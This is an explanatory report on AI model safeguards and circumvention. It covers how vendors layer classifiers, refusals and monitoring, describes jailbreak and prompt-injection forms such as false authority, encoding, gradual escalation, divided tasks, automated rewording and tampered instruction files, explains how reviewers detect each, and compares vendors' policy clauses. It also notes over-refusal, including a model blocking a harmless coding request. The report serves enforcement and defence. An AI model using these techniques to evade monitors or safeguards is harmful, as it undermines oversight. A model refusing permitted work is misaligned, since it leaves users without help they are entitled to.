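# Bypassing AI safeguards with prompts, code and configuration: what vendors forbid and how they detect it

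## The safeguards on an AI model and who controls them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that sell access to large language models (AI systems that generate text and code) restrict what those models will do. A model that can repair software can also write malware, and one that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm. A safeguard, also called a "guardrail" or "safety filter", is any measure that stops a model from giving prohibited help. Vendors also publish a usage policy, which sets out what people may use the products for, and they forbid anyone to get past the safeguards without permission. Deliberately getting past them is called circumvention. People attempt it with manipulative prompts, with code (which an AI often writes for them), and by changing settings or the instruction files that an AI agent loads.

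The vendor, the developer and the end user each have some control over a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers or a cloud partner's. The vendor trains and operates the model. A developer builds a product on it through an application programming interface (API). The end user types into that product or into the vendor's own app. One person can be both developer and end user, such as a programmer who runs a coding agent with a personal API key and writes both the standing instructions and the requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs, including customers of cloud resellers and the end users of other firms' products. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, whoever runs the model also decides which safeguards to keep.

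### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a software firm sells a code-review assistant built on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models. A customer uploads a file and asks whether a bug in it could let an attacker in.

The vendor has already decided whether this account may send requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes defences against fraudulent account creation. The company also warns or terminates accounts that show a pattern of violations, and some security and life-science professionals can apply for accounts with adjusted safeguards. These checks cover identity and history, not the question being asked. Here the software firm holds the account with Anthropic, and the customer has an account only with the firm, so Anthropic may know very little about the person asking.

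The question is then added to the system prompt, the standing instructions the firm wrote beforehand to set out what the assistant is for and what it should decline. Instructions from different parties can conflict, so vendors train their models to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI above developers and developers above users. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults by asking for something else. Text from outside, such as a web page, ranks lowest. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the 2025 rule as ignoring untrusted data by default. All of this depends on the model following its training, because the system prompt is only text and no separate mechanism enforces it.

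The next safeguard is the input classifier, a separate automated system, usually smaller than the main model, that labels a request as allowed or blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to Fable and cover everything the model takes in, including memory, search results and files. In the example, a line in the uploaded file can trigger a block even though the customer never typed it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories as cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other general harms. Instead of blocking a request, Anthropic can also respond to a classifier's verdict by adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer.

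If the request passes, the model itself may still refuse. Vendors train it to do this by showing it examples of good refusals and by rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model has to rely on the conversation and, as OpenAI acknowledges, rarely has information about the user's full situation or intent, or about what safeguards exist outside it. This is the main difficulty with the code-review customer's request, because a hired tester and an attacker can ask about the same bug in the same words. Anthropic writes that, for the riskier kinds of security work, the difference lies in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The uploaded file doesn't show who the customer is or whether they are authorised.

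A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier are easy to confuse, because the API reports both with the same stop code. Anthropic treats them as distinct, and developers can check the accompanying category field to see which classifier intervened. A model can also come without these safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 includes them and Mythos 5 does not.

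An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent and can cut the answer off partway. When that happens, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

When a classifier blocks a request, the system can send it to a less capable model, a process called fallback. As of late 2026, Anthropic passes blocked questions about offensive cybersecurity from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology or AI development to Opus 5. The customer sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The reasoning is that the classifiers guard abilities specific to the strongest models, so a weaker model can often answer at less risk. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Anthropic does not use fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

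Offline monitoring analyses stored conversations after the model has answered, so it cannot block an answer, but it can cover many exchanges at once. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, looking for conduct that appears harmful only in aggregate. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it would miss the pattern. Google's cloud service appears to store less by default. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated classifiers run first, and Google logs prompts when the classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs a closer look.

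### Who can change what

The division of control below follows Anthropic's arrangements, except for the rule on defaults, which is OpenAI's.

| Layer | Vendor | Developer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Decides who gets access and can suspend it | Can throttle or ban its own users | Can only supply information |
| System prompt | Can add instructions mid-conversation | Writes it | Usually has no access to it |
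| Classifiers | Builds them and sets their strictness | Can add its own screens; gets the category of a block | Gets a notice |
| Trained refusals | Sets them in training | Can change defaults, not hard rules | Can change some defaults |
| Fallback | Recommends a model for each category | Must switch it on in the API; can name up to three models | Can switch it off in the apps |
| Offline monitoring | Runs the analysis | Eligible firms can hold the logs and receive the flags | Has no control |

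The fallback row matters when judging a "changed setting". A user who turns off automatic switching has not bypassed any safeguard, because the classifier still runs and a blocked request pauses the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, and its policy states that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A log that shows a block, a changed setting and a reworded question may therefore record only a customer following the help page. Google's documentation likewise refers developers to instructions for configuring safety filters, so a looser filter there may be an option the vendor offers.

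Control over monitoring is changing. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, effective 9 June 2026. It notes that the rule changed nothing for consumer accounts, whose conversations it already kept, but affected organisations with zero-retention agreements. After regulated industries objected, Anthropic announced a system in which the customer stores the logs and automated analysis flags suspicious activity to the customer's own staff. The system does not require Anthropic employees to review the logs, so the first person to look at a suspected bypass may be the customer's security officer. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a comparable system the month before.

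### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so the user is attacking the vendor's restrictions. Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean an attack on an application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter has done nothing wrong, no safety rule about weapons or malware is involved, and the candidate never had access to the system.

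The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions of the two terms. Prompt injection requires an application to combine a developer's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text in one prompt. Jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into the model itself.

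Vendors' terms do not follow this. Anthropic forbids intentionally bypassing guardrails and gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives prompt injection as its example of trying to circumvent safety protections. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) also forbid jailbreaking by name, with an exception for Google's own testing programmes. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes the clause.

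Treating jailbreaks and prompt injection as the same thing is somewhat understandable, since the categories overlap. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* groups jailbreaks with "direct" prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, and separates both from "indirect" injection, where the user is trusted and the hostile text arrives in an email, a web page or a tool's output. For enforcement, this distinction is more useful than the one between jailbreaks and injections. If a web page hijacks someone's assistant, that person's account will contain an injection attempt even though they are the victim. A reviewer therefore has to establish who wrote the offending text before deciding whether to call it a jailbreak or an injection.

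### Why models are vulnerable

Both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question, any uploaded file and its own earlier words as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Markers in the sequence label each stretch as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. These labels are part of the input too, and the model has to learn in training to give them weight.

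Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the commands and the form's contents separately, so the database engine can never interpret the contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because internally they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. Training a model to favour certain instructions, or marking certain passages as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

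In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role labels determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the probes could learn nothing else. When they ran the probes on a real conversation in one open-weight model, the style of the text outweighed its label. The probes gave passages from a particular role an 85 percent probability of belonging to that role under the correct labels, 83 percent with all labels removed, and 85 percent under another role's label. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where they found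 the most.

The same experiments suggest that training offers some protection. Standard injections against an agent succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26 percent of the time. An attack designed to imitate a more trusted role succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and that this fails against unfamiliar ones. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-5 family, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the underlying problem remains. Anthropic still advises developers to confine outside text to tool results, to state where it came from, and to give the model only the secrets and permissions it needs, so that a successful injection does little damage.

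Vendors expect some bypass attempts to succeed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. OpenAI adds that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may behave well in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The closest thing to a joint industry position is *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers. It says that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. Someone can similarly evade classifiers that prompt a language model for a verdict by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

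Developers therefore use several layers of safeguards, each meant to catch some of what the others miss. Making any layer stricter has drawbacks. Developers can keep patching the weaknesses they find, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that these corrections can cause over-refusal, where a model turns away people with ordinary medical questions.

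## Forms of circumvention and the signs they leave

A reviewer has to work out from a flagged conversation's text, settings and timestamps whether someone was trying to get past a safeguard or just doing their job. Where an attempt leaves traces depends largely on which weakness it exploits.

Researchers most often name two weaknesses in how vendors train models to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attempts the same way. Competing objectives arise because vendors train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Attempts that exploit this weakness set one aim against the other, so that refusing looks like failing at the task. Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's abilities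 extend beyond its safety training. A model may handle an unusual way of writing well even though its safety training included few harmful requests written that way.

This division doesn't cover a task that someone splits into requests that are each acceptable, or a program that keeps trying until something works. Reviewers also can't use it to decide how much of the record to read, which differs from form to form.

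| Form | What it exploits | Least a reviewer must read to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| False role or authority | Competing objectives | The message and the account's record |
| Fictional framing | Competing objectives | The request together with the answer |
| Disguised or encoded text | Mismatched generalisation | The request together with the answer |
| Gradual escalation | The weight a model gives to earlier turns | The whole conversation |
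| Divided task | The narrow view each safeguard has | Several conversations, sometimes several accounts |
| Code as a disguise | Either training weakness | The whole file and the answer |
| Code as a tool | Cheap, fast retries | The sequence of requests over time |
| Changed setting | Trust in standing instructions | The instructions, and who changed them |

Real attempts often combine several forms. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack a small Italian-language model, then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations with one or more of seven families of techniques. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published methods, also uses seven types, but defines them differently and gives each method only one label. For enforcement it is better to record every form present, because a reviewer who writes down only "fiction"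 may leave out a false claim of authority that came with it.

### Manipulative prompts

People can tell a model to play a character who has no restrictions, claim to be an administrator, or say that their profession entitles them to an answer. But developers routinely give the model a role in the system prompt, and security testers often state their job, which an impostor can do in the same words. Authorised security tests normally include gaining access by unexpected means and developing exploits. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in mid-2026, however, it said it expected to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors, so a user's statement in the chat was not meant to be enough.

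The best sign is a claim that the model's rules no longer apply. Such a claim is about the safeguard itself, whereas a role that sets the model's tone or expertise affects how it answers. A legitimate user has little reason to make the claim, because vendors grant extra permissions through the account and not through a message. A reviewer can also check whether the claimed role changes between attempts while the request stays the same. Neither check helps much when someone makes a single plausible claim and sticks to it, which leaves the account's record as the only evidence.

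Fictional framing puts the request inside a story, a joke or a thought experiment. Giarrusso and colleagues group it with role play and with harmful requests presented as academic research. Novelists write about poisoners and researchers study extremists, so the test is how much usable detail the answer contains, not how the request is framed. If someone could delete the characters and the plot and still have working instructions, the story was there to disguise the request.

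Xu and colleagues build this idea into their definition of a successful jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful prompt, P, that the model would normally refuse, and disguises it. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded by comparing the model's response with P, not with the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Researchers can do this because they wrote P, but a reviewer has only the disguised prompt and the response, and has to infer what P was. This is easier when the model complied, because the response usually reveals the prompt's purpose. After a refusal, the reviewer may have little evidence of it.

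Disguising or encoding a request changes how it looks but not what it means. *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, notes that the disguise can hide the text from human reviewers as well as automated filters. But developers routinely paste in machine-readable data, compressed scripts and foreign-language text, so a filter that treated all unreadable text as hostile would be useless on a coding platform.

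Circumvention can often be detected from how the answer relates to the request. Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers, which judged inputs and outputs separately, missed attempts that linked the two in hidden ways, such as by having the model answer in harmless-sounding substitute terms. Such an answer looks innocent unless it is read with the request that set up the substitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt with a single classifier that read both the input and the output. The model's internal activity can also reveal circumvention, because the model has to work out what a disguised request means to answer it. Anthropic considers these internal states harder to manipulate than the final text.

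Heavy disguise also worsens the answers an attacker gets. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, Anthropic saw the model's score fall from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent with some techniques. An unusually poor answer is a weak sign of circumvention at best, though, and the drop varied so much between techniques that Anthropic expects attackers to find ones that reduce performance less.

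Users can disguise a request without any technical trick. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operator was using Claude to score staff. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The log of such an exchange shows an objection followed by a new description of the same task. Rewording alone isn't evidence of circumvention, because users who have been misunderstood also reword their requests. But they do so by adding information or narrowing what they ask for.

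In gradual escalation, a user spreads the attempt over a conversation, starting with harmless questions and going slightly further with each one. People also learn this way, as when a student moves from general chemistry to a particular reaction. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that many deployed guardrails classify text by the kind of harm it contains, and that these labels pick up little from the intermediate steps because the harm becomes explicit only late. Their conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts each, so even short exchanges can escalate gradually.

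A reviewer should look at where the conversation is heading and what each request is based on. Later questions in an honest exchange follow from the subject, while those in a manipulative one tend to rely on the model's own earlier answers, treating each concession as a reason for the next. The reviewer can ask whether the model would have refused the last request if it had come first. If so, the reviewer needs to check whether the earlier turns supplied real context or only led the model to the request in small steps.

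Unlike the methods above, dividing a task into harmless-looking requests can work without the model making any mistake. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to get a remote job under a false identity. They ask for help with a cover letter, then with interview questions, and each answer is one that any careers adviser would give. The paper concludes that defenders cannot detect this kind of misuse from individual prompts and need memory across conversations.

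*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, at modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack divided into pieces within one context, but only about a fifth of those spread over separate accounts. In the separate transcripts, each piece looked like ordinary engineering work. The attack becomes visible when an analyst groups related sessions, because the pieces have features in common that come from their shared goal.

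Monitors can sometimes detect a divided task before its final request. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an AI agent working through such a task typically does something harmful in its own right, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the one that completes the goal. The benchmark gives monitors no credit for flagging too early, which seems right because the first piece of a divided task may be no different from an honest user's request, and a rule that punished it would punish the honest user too.

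### Code and configuration as a disguise

A request can be written as a program, a policy document or a settings file. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* lists demands for a strict output format among the common strategies, and Giarrusso and colleagues include requests for code that would carry out a harmful aim indirectly. Anthropic also reports a variant in which someone scatters the pieces of a harmful question through a codebase, so that each looks harmless until the model puts them together.

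All of this closely resembles the ordinary work of coding assistants, which read whole repositories, combine information from many files, and return results in rigid formats that other software can use. A classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to block one reported bypass also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic lists debugging among the uses that its cybersecurity classifiers are not intended to block.

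The most reliable sign that code is a disguise is that it has no purpose except to deliver text to the model. In ordinary work, the developer wants the program to run and asks about its behaviour. When the code is a disguise, the model's reply addresses the text in the file and not the program. Reviewers can often tell the two apart by asking what the file would do without an AI model, although unfinished code and test data may also do nothing useful on their own.

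A fake policy or settings file is made to look authoritative. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its role label, which suggests why a model might give such a file more weight than it deserves. The vendor's log still records how the text arrived, so a reviewer can spot the mismatch when a document is written as if it sets the model's rules but came in as a user's message or an uploaded file. Companies also upload real policy documents for summarising and editing, and those are full of commands too, so the mismatch matters when the conversation then treats the document as binding on the model.

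### Code as a tool

Programs can also generate jailbreak prompts. Xu and colleagues find that a second language model can write, rephrase and refine them with little manual effort. NIST adds that this needs only ordinary query access to the target, so anyone with an API account can try it.

Automated attacks leave different signs in the logs from handwritten prompts. Handwritten prompts tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect, so Anthropic's older developer guidance recommends filtering inputs for known jailbreaking language. This filtering is much less useful against automated rewording. Xu and colleagues rate six published methods that rely mainly on a second model, and all six produce more than 100 variants for a single goal. Other programs search for strings of characters that push the model towards compliance. These strings may be gibberish, which a filter can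 catch by measuring how improbable the text is, but NIST notes that attackers can add a constraint that keeps the text looking normal.

Since the wording varies, a reviewer has to look for the goal that the requests share. Programmers build automatic retries into almost everything, so a burst of similar requests is not suspicious in itself. An ordinary retry resends the same request after a technical fault. A developer's test suite sends a fixed list of prompts, some of them perhaps deliberately hostile, and continues regardless of the answers. A program searching for a bypass rewords the same request after each refusal, then stops or changes its approach once the model complies. Safety researchers run adaptive programs too, and their logs look identical, so a reviewer needs a record of permission to distinguish them from attackers.

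Automated attempts also leave traces across accounts. Brown and colleagues built their monitor to find tasks split into parts, but during two months of adversarial testing it also caught standard jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

Other programs sit between the user and the model. Many companies run such a gateway to control costs, keep logs or switch between vendors. From outside, the gateway may look like one busy customer, and it can also conceal who is making the requests. Anthropic reports that, in the spring of 2026, a hacktivist rotated stolen API keys through a local proxy, which blended the attacks with the traffic of the keys' owners. This method needs no clever prompt because it targets the account check. The signs of misuse are a key that starts doing work unlike anything its owner has done before, or several unrelated keys that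 begin to follow the same routine, rather than the gateway itself.

Use of a programming interface is a poor signal of risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 percent had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users of coding agents, the API and the chat interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the scoring system gave extra points for using the API or a coding agent. The number of attack techniques an account used was also only weakly related to its risk (a correlation of 0.27). The most dangerous operation in the data used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

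That operation stood out for the software around the model, which let it chain the stages of an attack and act on the results without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for such multistep autonomous work. But their data can't show how well those signals would perform, because it covers only banned accounts. Legitimate companies also build agents that run for hours and choose their own next step, and the study has no sample of them for comparison.

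### Changed settings

A person can also try to change an AI agent's configuration or memory before making a request. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's system prompt, its knowledge sources and the settings of its connected tools, as well as switching off controls that require a human to approve risky actions. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes getting a model to save instructions or preferences that shape its later behaviour. In both cases the change persists, so the message that triggers the harmful answer may contain nothing unusual.

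Changing settings is a routine part of using these tools. Developers write system prompts because the vendor asks them to, and people who use coding agents keep instruction files so that they don't have to repeat themselves. Some also turn off approval prompts on a machine where the agent can do no damage. MITRE's main concern is an intruder who tampers with somebody else's agent, in which case the owner is the victim. As with switching off fallback, it is hard to call it circumvention when an owner uses an option the vendor offers.

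NIST suggests that vendors can weaken some attacks by limiting users' control over generation settings, such as the randomness of the output, or by returning less information about the probabilities behind each word. It warns that these limits can interfere with legitimate uses. A developer who changes the randomness setting is almost always tuning a product, so the change suggests circumvention only when it accompanies suspicious text.

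An instruction file's content can be evidence of circumvention. A normal file describes the project, including which conventions to follow, which tests to run and what the product must never tell a customer. A suspicious one covers the safeguards, for instance how the agent should respond to its own refusals or keep its work from attracting attention. Anthropic found influence operations that kept shared files of evasion rules and reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Reuse is normal for such files, but it also helps the defender. The agent sends the text to the vendor whenever it loads the file, so a distinctive passage can link sessions and accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. The link shows only a common source, since thousands of innocent developers may have copied the same public template.

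Timing and authorship are the remaining clues. A reviewer can compare a system prompt before and after a change, check whether a previously blocked request succeeded soon afterwards, and ask who had permission to edit the file. The customer holds much of this information. A vendor receives the instructions the agent loads but may never learn who edited them, or that someone disabled an approval step on their own computer.

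MITRE also counts altering a model's weights or removing its safety mechanisms as jailbreaking. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the requests never reach the vendor, so the vendor has no logs to check for signs of circumvention.

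## What vendors' terms forbid, and which acts they catch

A usage policy is part of a contract, so a reviewer who accuses someone of circumvention must cite terms that person accepted. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected these policies from 30 developers and described them as legally binding bans on using a model for specific purposes. Most of the rules cover what people produce, such as malware or harassment. The rule against circumvention protects the safeguards themselves, and someone can break it without producing anything else the policy bans.

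Vendors often spread the relevant terms over several documents. OpenAI has at least four. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, apply to all its services. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, who have their own terms. Its *Services Agreement* covers businesses and developers. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), written for people who use OpenAI's agent, repeats the ban on bypassing safety measures. Anthropic's arrangement is simpler for consumers because its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract.

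*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examines how third parties exploit access to AI products. The researchers started from the terms linked on each product's official site or sign-up page, then followed references to product-specific agreements and acceptable use policies, and read the small print of free offers. They could not obtain the agreement for two of the services. A reviewer can follow the same route, and should also record the version of the terms, because the wording changes. OpenAI promises individuals 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

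### The clauses side by side

The Anthropic policy in the table below took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google last modified its policy in December 2024. Groq, which published its *Acceptable Use & Responsible AI Policy* in 2025, mainly hosts open-weight models made by others. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the software company Wind River reproduces, covers a model that people can run on their own machines.

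The terms of the French developer Mistral are the least certain. The 28 November version of its *Usage Policy* (2025) has no clause on circumvention. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and AI Safety Filter Circumvention* quotes one from an April 2026 version: "You shall not try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters." ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* quotes the neighbouring ban on compromising security from a later version, dated 11 June 2026, but not the sentence on filters. Anyone relying on that sentence needs to check that it is still in Mistral's policy.

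| Text | Forbidden act | Intent | Harmful result required? | Permission | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Bypassing or interfering with capabilities, restrictions or guardrails | "Intentionally" | No; harmful output is an example | Prior authorisation | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI, usage policies | "Circumventing our safeguards"; "unsolicited safety testing"; attempts to extract protected reasoning | Not mentioned | No | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
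| OpenAI, terms of use | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations; circumventing rate limits or restrictions | Not mentioned | No | None in the clause | Suspension, termination or deletion of the account |
| Google, generative AI policy | Producing or distributing content that facilitates circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters | Not mentioned | No | Possible exceptions for education, documentary work, science, art or public benefit | Notice; restrictions after repeated violations |
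| Groq, acceptable use policy | Circumventing any aspect of the service; prompting models to break policy | "Intentionally", for circumvention | Only for prompting: the model's conduct must break policy | On request, for customers with adequate safeguards | Groq may "investigate and enforce" |
| Mistral, April 2026 version | Trying to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters | Implied by "try" | No | None in the clause | Suspension or termination; report to authorities where appropriate |
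| Meta, Llama 4 policy | Circumventing or removing usage restrictions or safety measures; enabling functions that Meta disabled | "Intentionally" | No | None in the clause | None in the clause |

None of these vendors has a general rule that an act must have a harmful result to count as circumvention. OpenAI's terms forbid "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and list bypassing safety mitigations as an example, so OpenAI treats the bypass itself as abuse.

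The vendors differ more on intent. Anthropic, Groq and Meta include the word "intentionally", and OpenAI and Google leave it out. The difference may be small, because "circumvent" already suggests a purpose, and few people would use it of a user who got past a filter without noticing. But a vendor whose rule lacks "intentionally" has less to prove about what the user was thinking. Meta used nearly the same clause without that word for Chameleon, an earlier model. Meta is unlikely to have wanted stricter treatment for Chameleon's users, so a reviewer shouldn't rely too heavily on whether the word appears.

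The terms are less clear about failed attempts. Mistral's rule covers them because it includes the word "try". Google says its systems and reviewers look for attempts to circumvent safety protections. OpenAI forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning or reverse engineer its services, but doesn't explicitly forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic forbids people to "bypass or interfere with" guardrails, and a jailbreak that the model refused may or may not count as interference. Anthropic reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, so this ambiguity may make little practical difference to its users. A company writing its own rule should still mention attempts, because failed ones will make up much of what its reviewers see.

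OpenAI alone names "unsolicited safety testing" as a separate offence. Someone who sends a model a few hundred harmful-looking prompts to measure how often it refuses has broken this rule, even if the model refuses every time. The same person has a decent defence under Anthropic's bypass clause, although the prompts might break other rules. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited safety testing", and a literal reading could include a parent who checks what ChatGPT tells a teenager about diets. It doesn't define "safeguards" either. Both terms were already in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, according to a copy in the documentation of Databricks, a data company.

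### Whether a harmful purpose still matters

Anthropic's policy once made a harmful purpose part of the offence. Before that, it had no rule on jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited people from interfering with its products or compromising the security of computer systems. Anthropic could perhaps have stretched those rules to cover a jailbreak, but it would mostly have had to rely on what the jailbreak produced.

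The June 2024 version introduced a clause in which Anthropic forbade bypassing capabilities or restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" unless it had approved the use case. Someone who tricked the model into writing a rude but harmless limerick therefore had not broken the clause. The current version forbids intentional bypass without permission, and mentions harmful output after the words "including by", next to circumvention of the sign-up or log-in process. If both are read as examples of forbidden bypass, the clause now covers the limerick too.

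The mention of harmful outputs is hard to read as exempting harmless tricks, because the sentence also gives the example of getting round the log-in process, which has nothing to do with what a model writes. Anthropic made the change between June 2024 and November 2026. ConductAtlas doesn't mention it in a summary of the November revision, which focuses more on weapons, access for security researchers and the new power to issue warnings.

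Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting. In 2024 it would restrict an account if it learned that the user had violated the policy, whereas now it may do so if it suspects a violation. There are now more penalties short of suspension, including warnings and limits. Anthropic could already issue warnings in 2023. It could also adjust the safety settings of a user's product then, a penalty that the current policy doesn't list.

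Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the update as using simpler language and clearer examples, without adding rules or changing enforcement. Because new wording doesn't always mean a new rule, a reviewer comparing two versions of a policy should check whether the acts that break it have changed.

Anthropic's broader clause is easier to accept because the same policy doesn't treat a block alone as a sign of a violation. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code refused, with an error message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. An employer who read that message in a log might well have concluded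 that the developer had done something wrong. Under the November policy, a reviewer needs evidence of what the user did beyond the classifier's decision to block the request.

### Getting past somebody else's safeguards

Anthropic separately forbids people to use its products to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". The ban appears among its rules on fraud and abuse, and the June 2024 version had no equivalent.

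Suppose a programmer has Claude write a script that keeps rewording a prohibited question until another company's chatbot answers it. If Claude writes the script when asked plainly, the programmer has not bypassed any of Anthropic's safeguards, but the rule on other platforms still applies. Running the script may also break the other company's policy. That company's logs will contain the stream of prompts, while Anthropic's will contain only the writing of the script, so neither company's staff sees everything the programmer did.

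The rule reaches well beyond AI. Because it includes the "terms" of other services, it covers a small shop that uses Claude to collect prices from a website whose terms forbid automated collection. It also lacks two limits found in the bypass clause: the word "intentionally" and an exception for people with permission. This makes it unclear whether a security firm may use Claude to test a client's chatbot at the client's request. Anthropic allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation, but only in the section on compromising computer systems, which doesn't contain the rule on other platforms. The sensible reading is that a firm doesn't circumvent a guardrail when the guardrail's owner has hired it to try, but Anthropic could settle the matter by repeating the exception in the rule on other platforms.

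Google covers its own safeguards and those of others in one rule. The heading refers to the security of "others' or Google's services", and the text below it prohibits content that facilitates the circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters. This seems to include someone who has Gemini write a jailbreak for a rival's model, and someone who publishes the result without using it. OpenAI's main clause protects only "our safeguards". To act against the programmer in the example, OpenAI would have to rely on its rule on the "compromise, or breach of another's system", which fits hacking into a system better than jailbreaking a chatbot. Groq and Mistral forbid attacks on other systems in similarly general terms.

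It can also be unclear whose safeguard someone has bypassed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes the guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can use them to block users' requests, check the final output or inspect what the agent passes to its tools. OpenAI supplies the framework, but developers write the rules. If an airline limits its assistant to discussing bookings and a customer persuades it to write poetry, the customer has bypassed the airline's safeguard. The phrase "our safeguards" in OpenAI's policy doesn't naturally cover that safeguard, so the airline would have to rely on its own terms. Anthropic's policy binds the end users of other firms' products, and its rule on other services looks broad enough to cover the airline's guardrail. Developers who delete a rule they wrote aren't circumventing a safeguard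 under either policy.

### Hidden reasoning and the reach of "safeguards"

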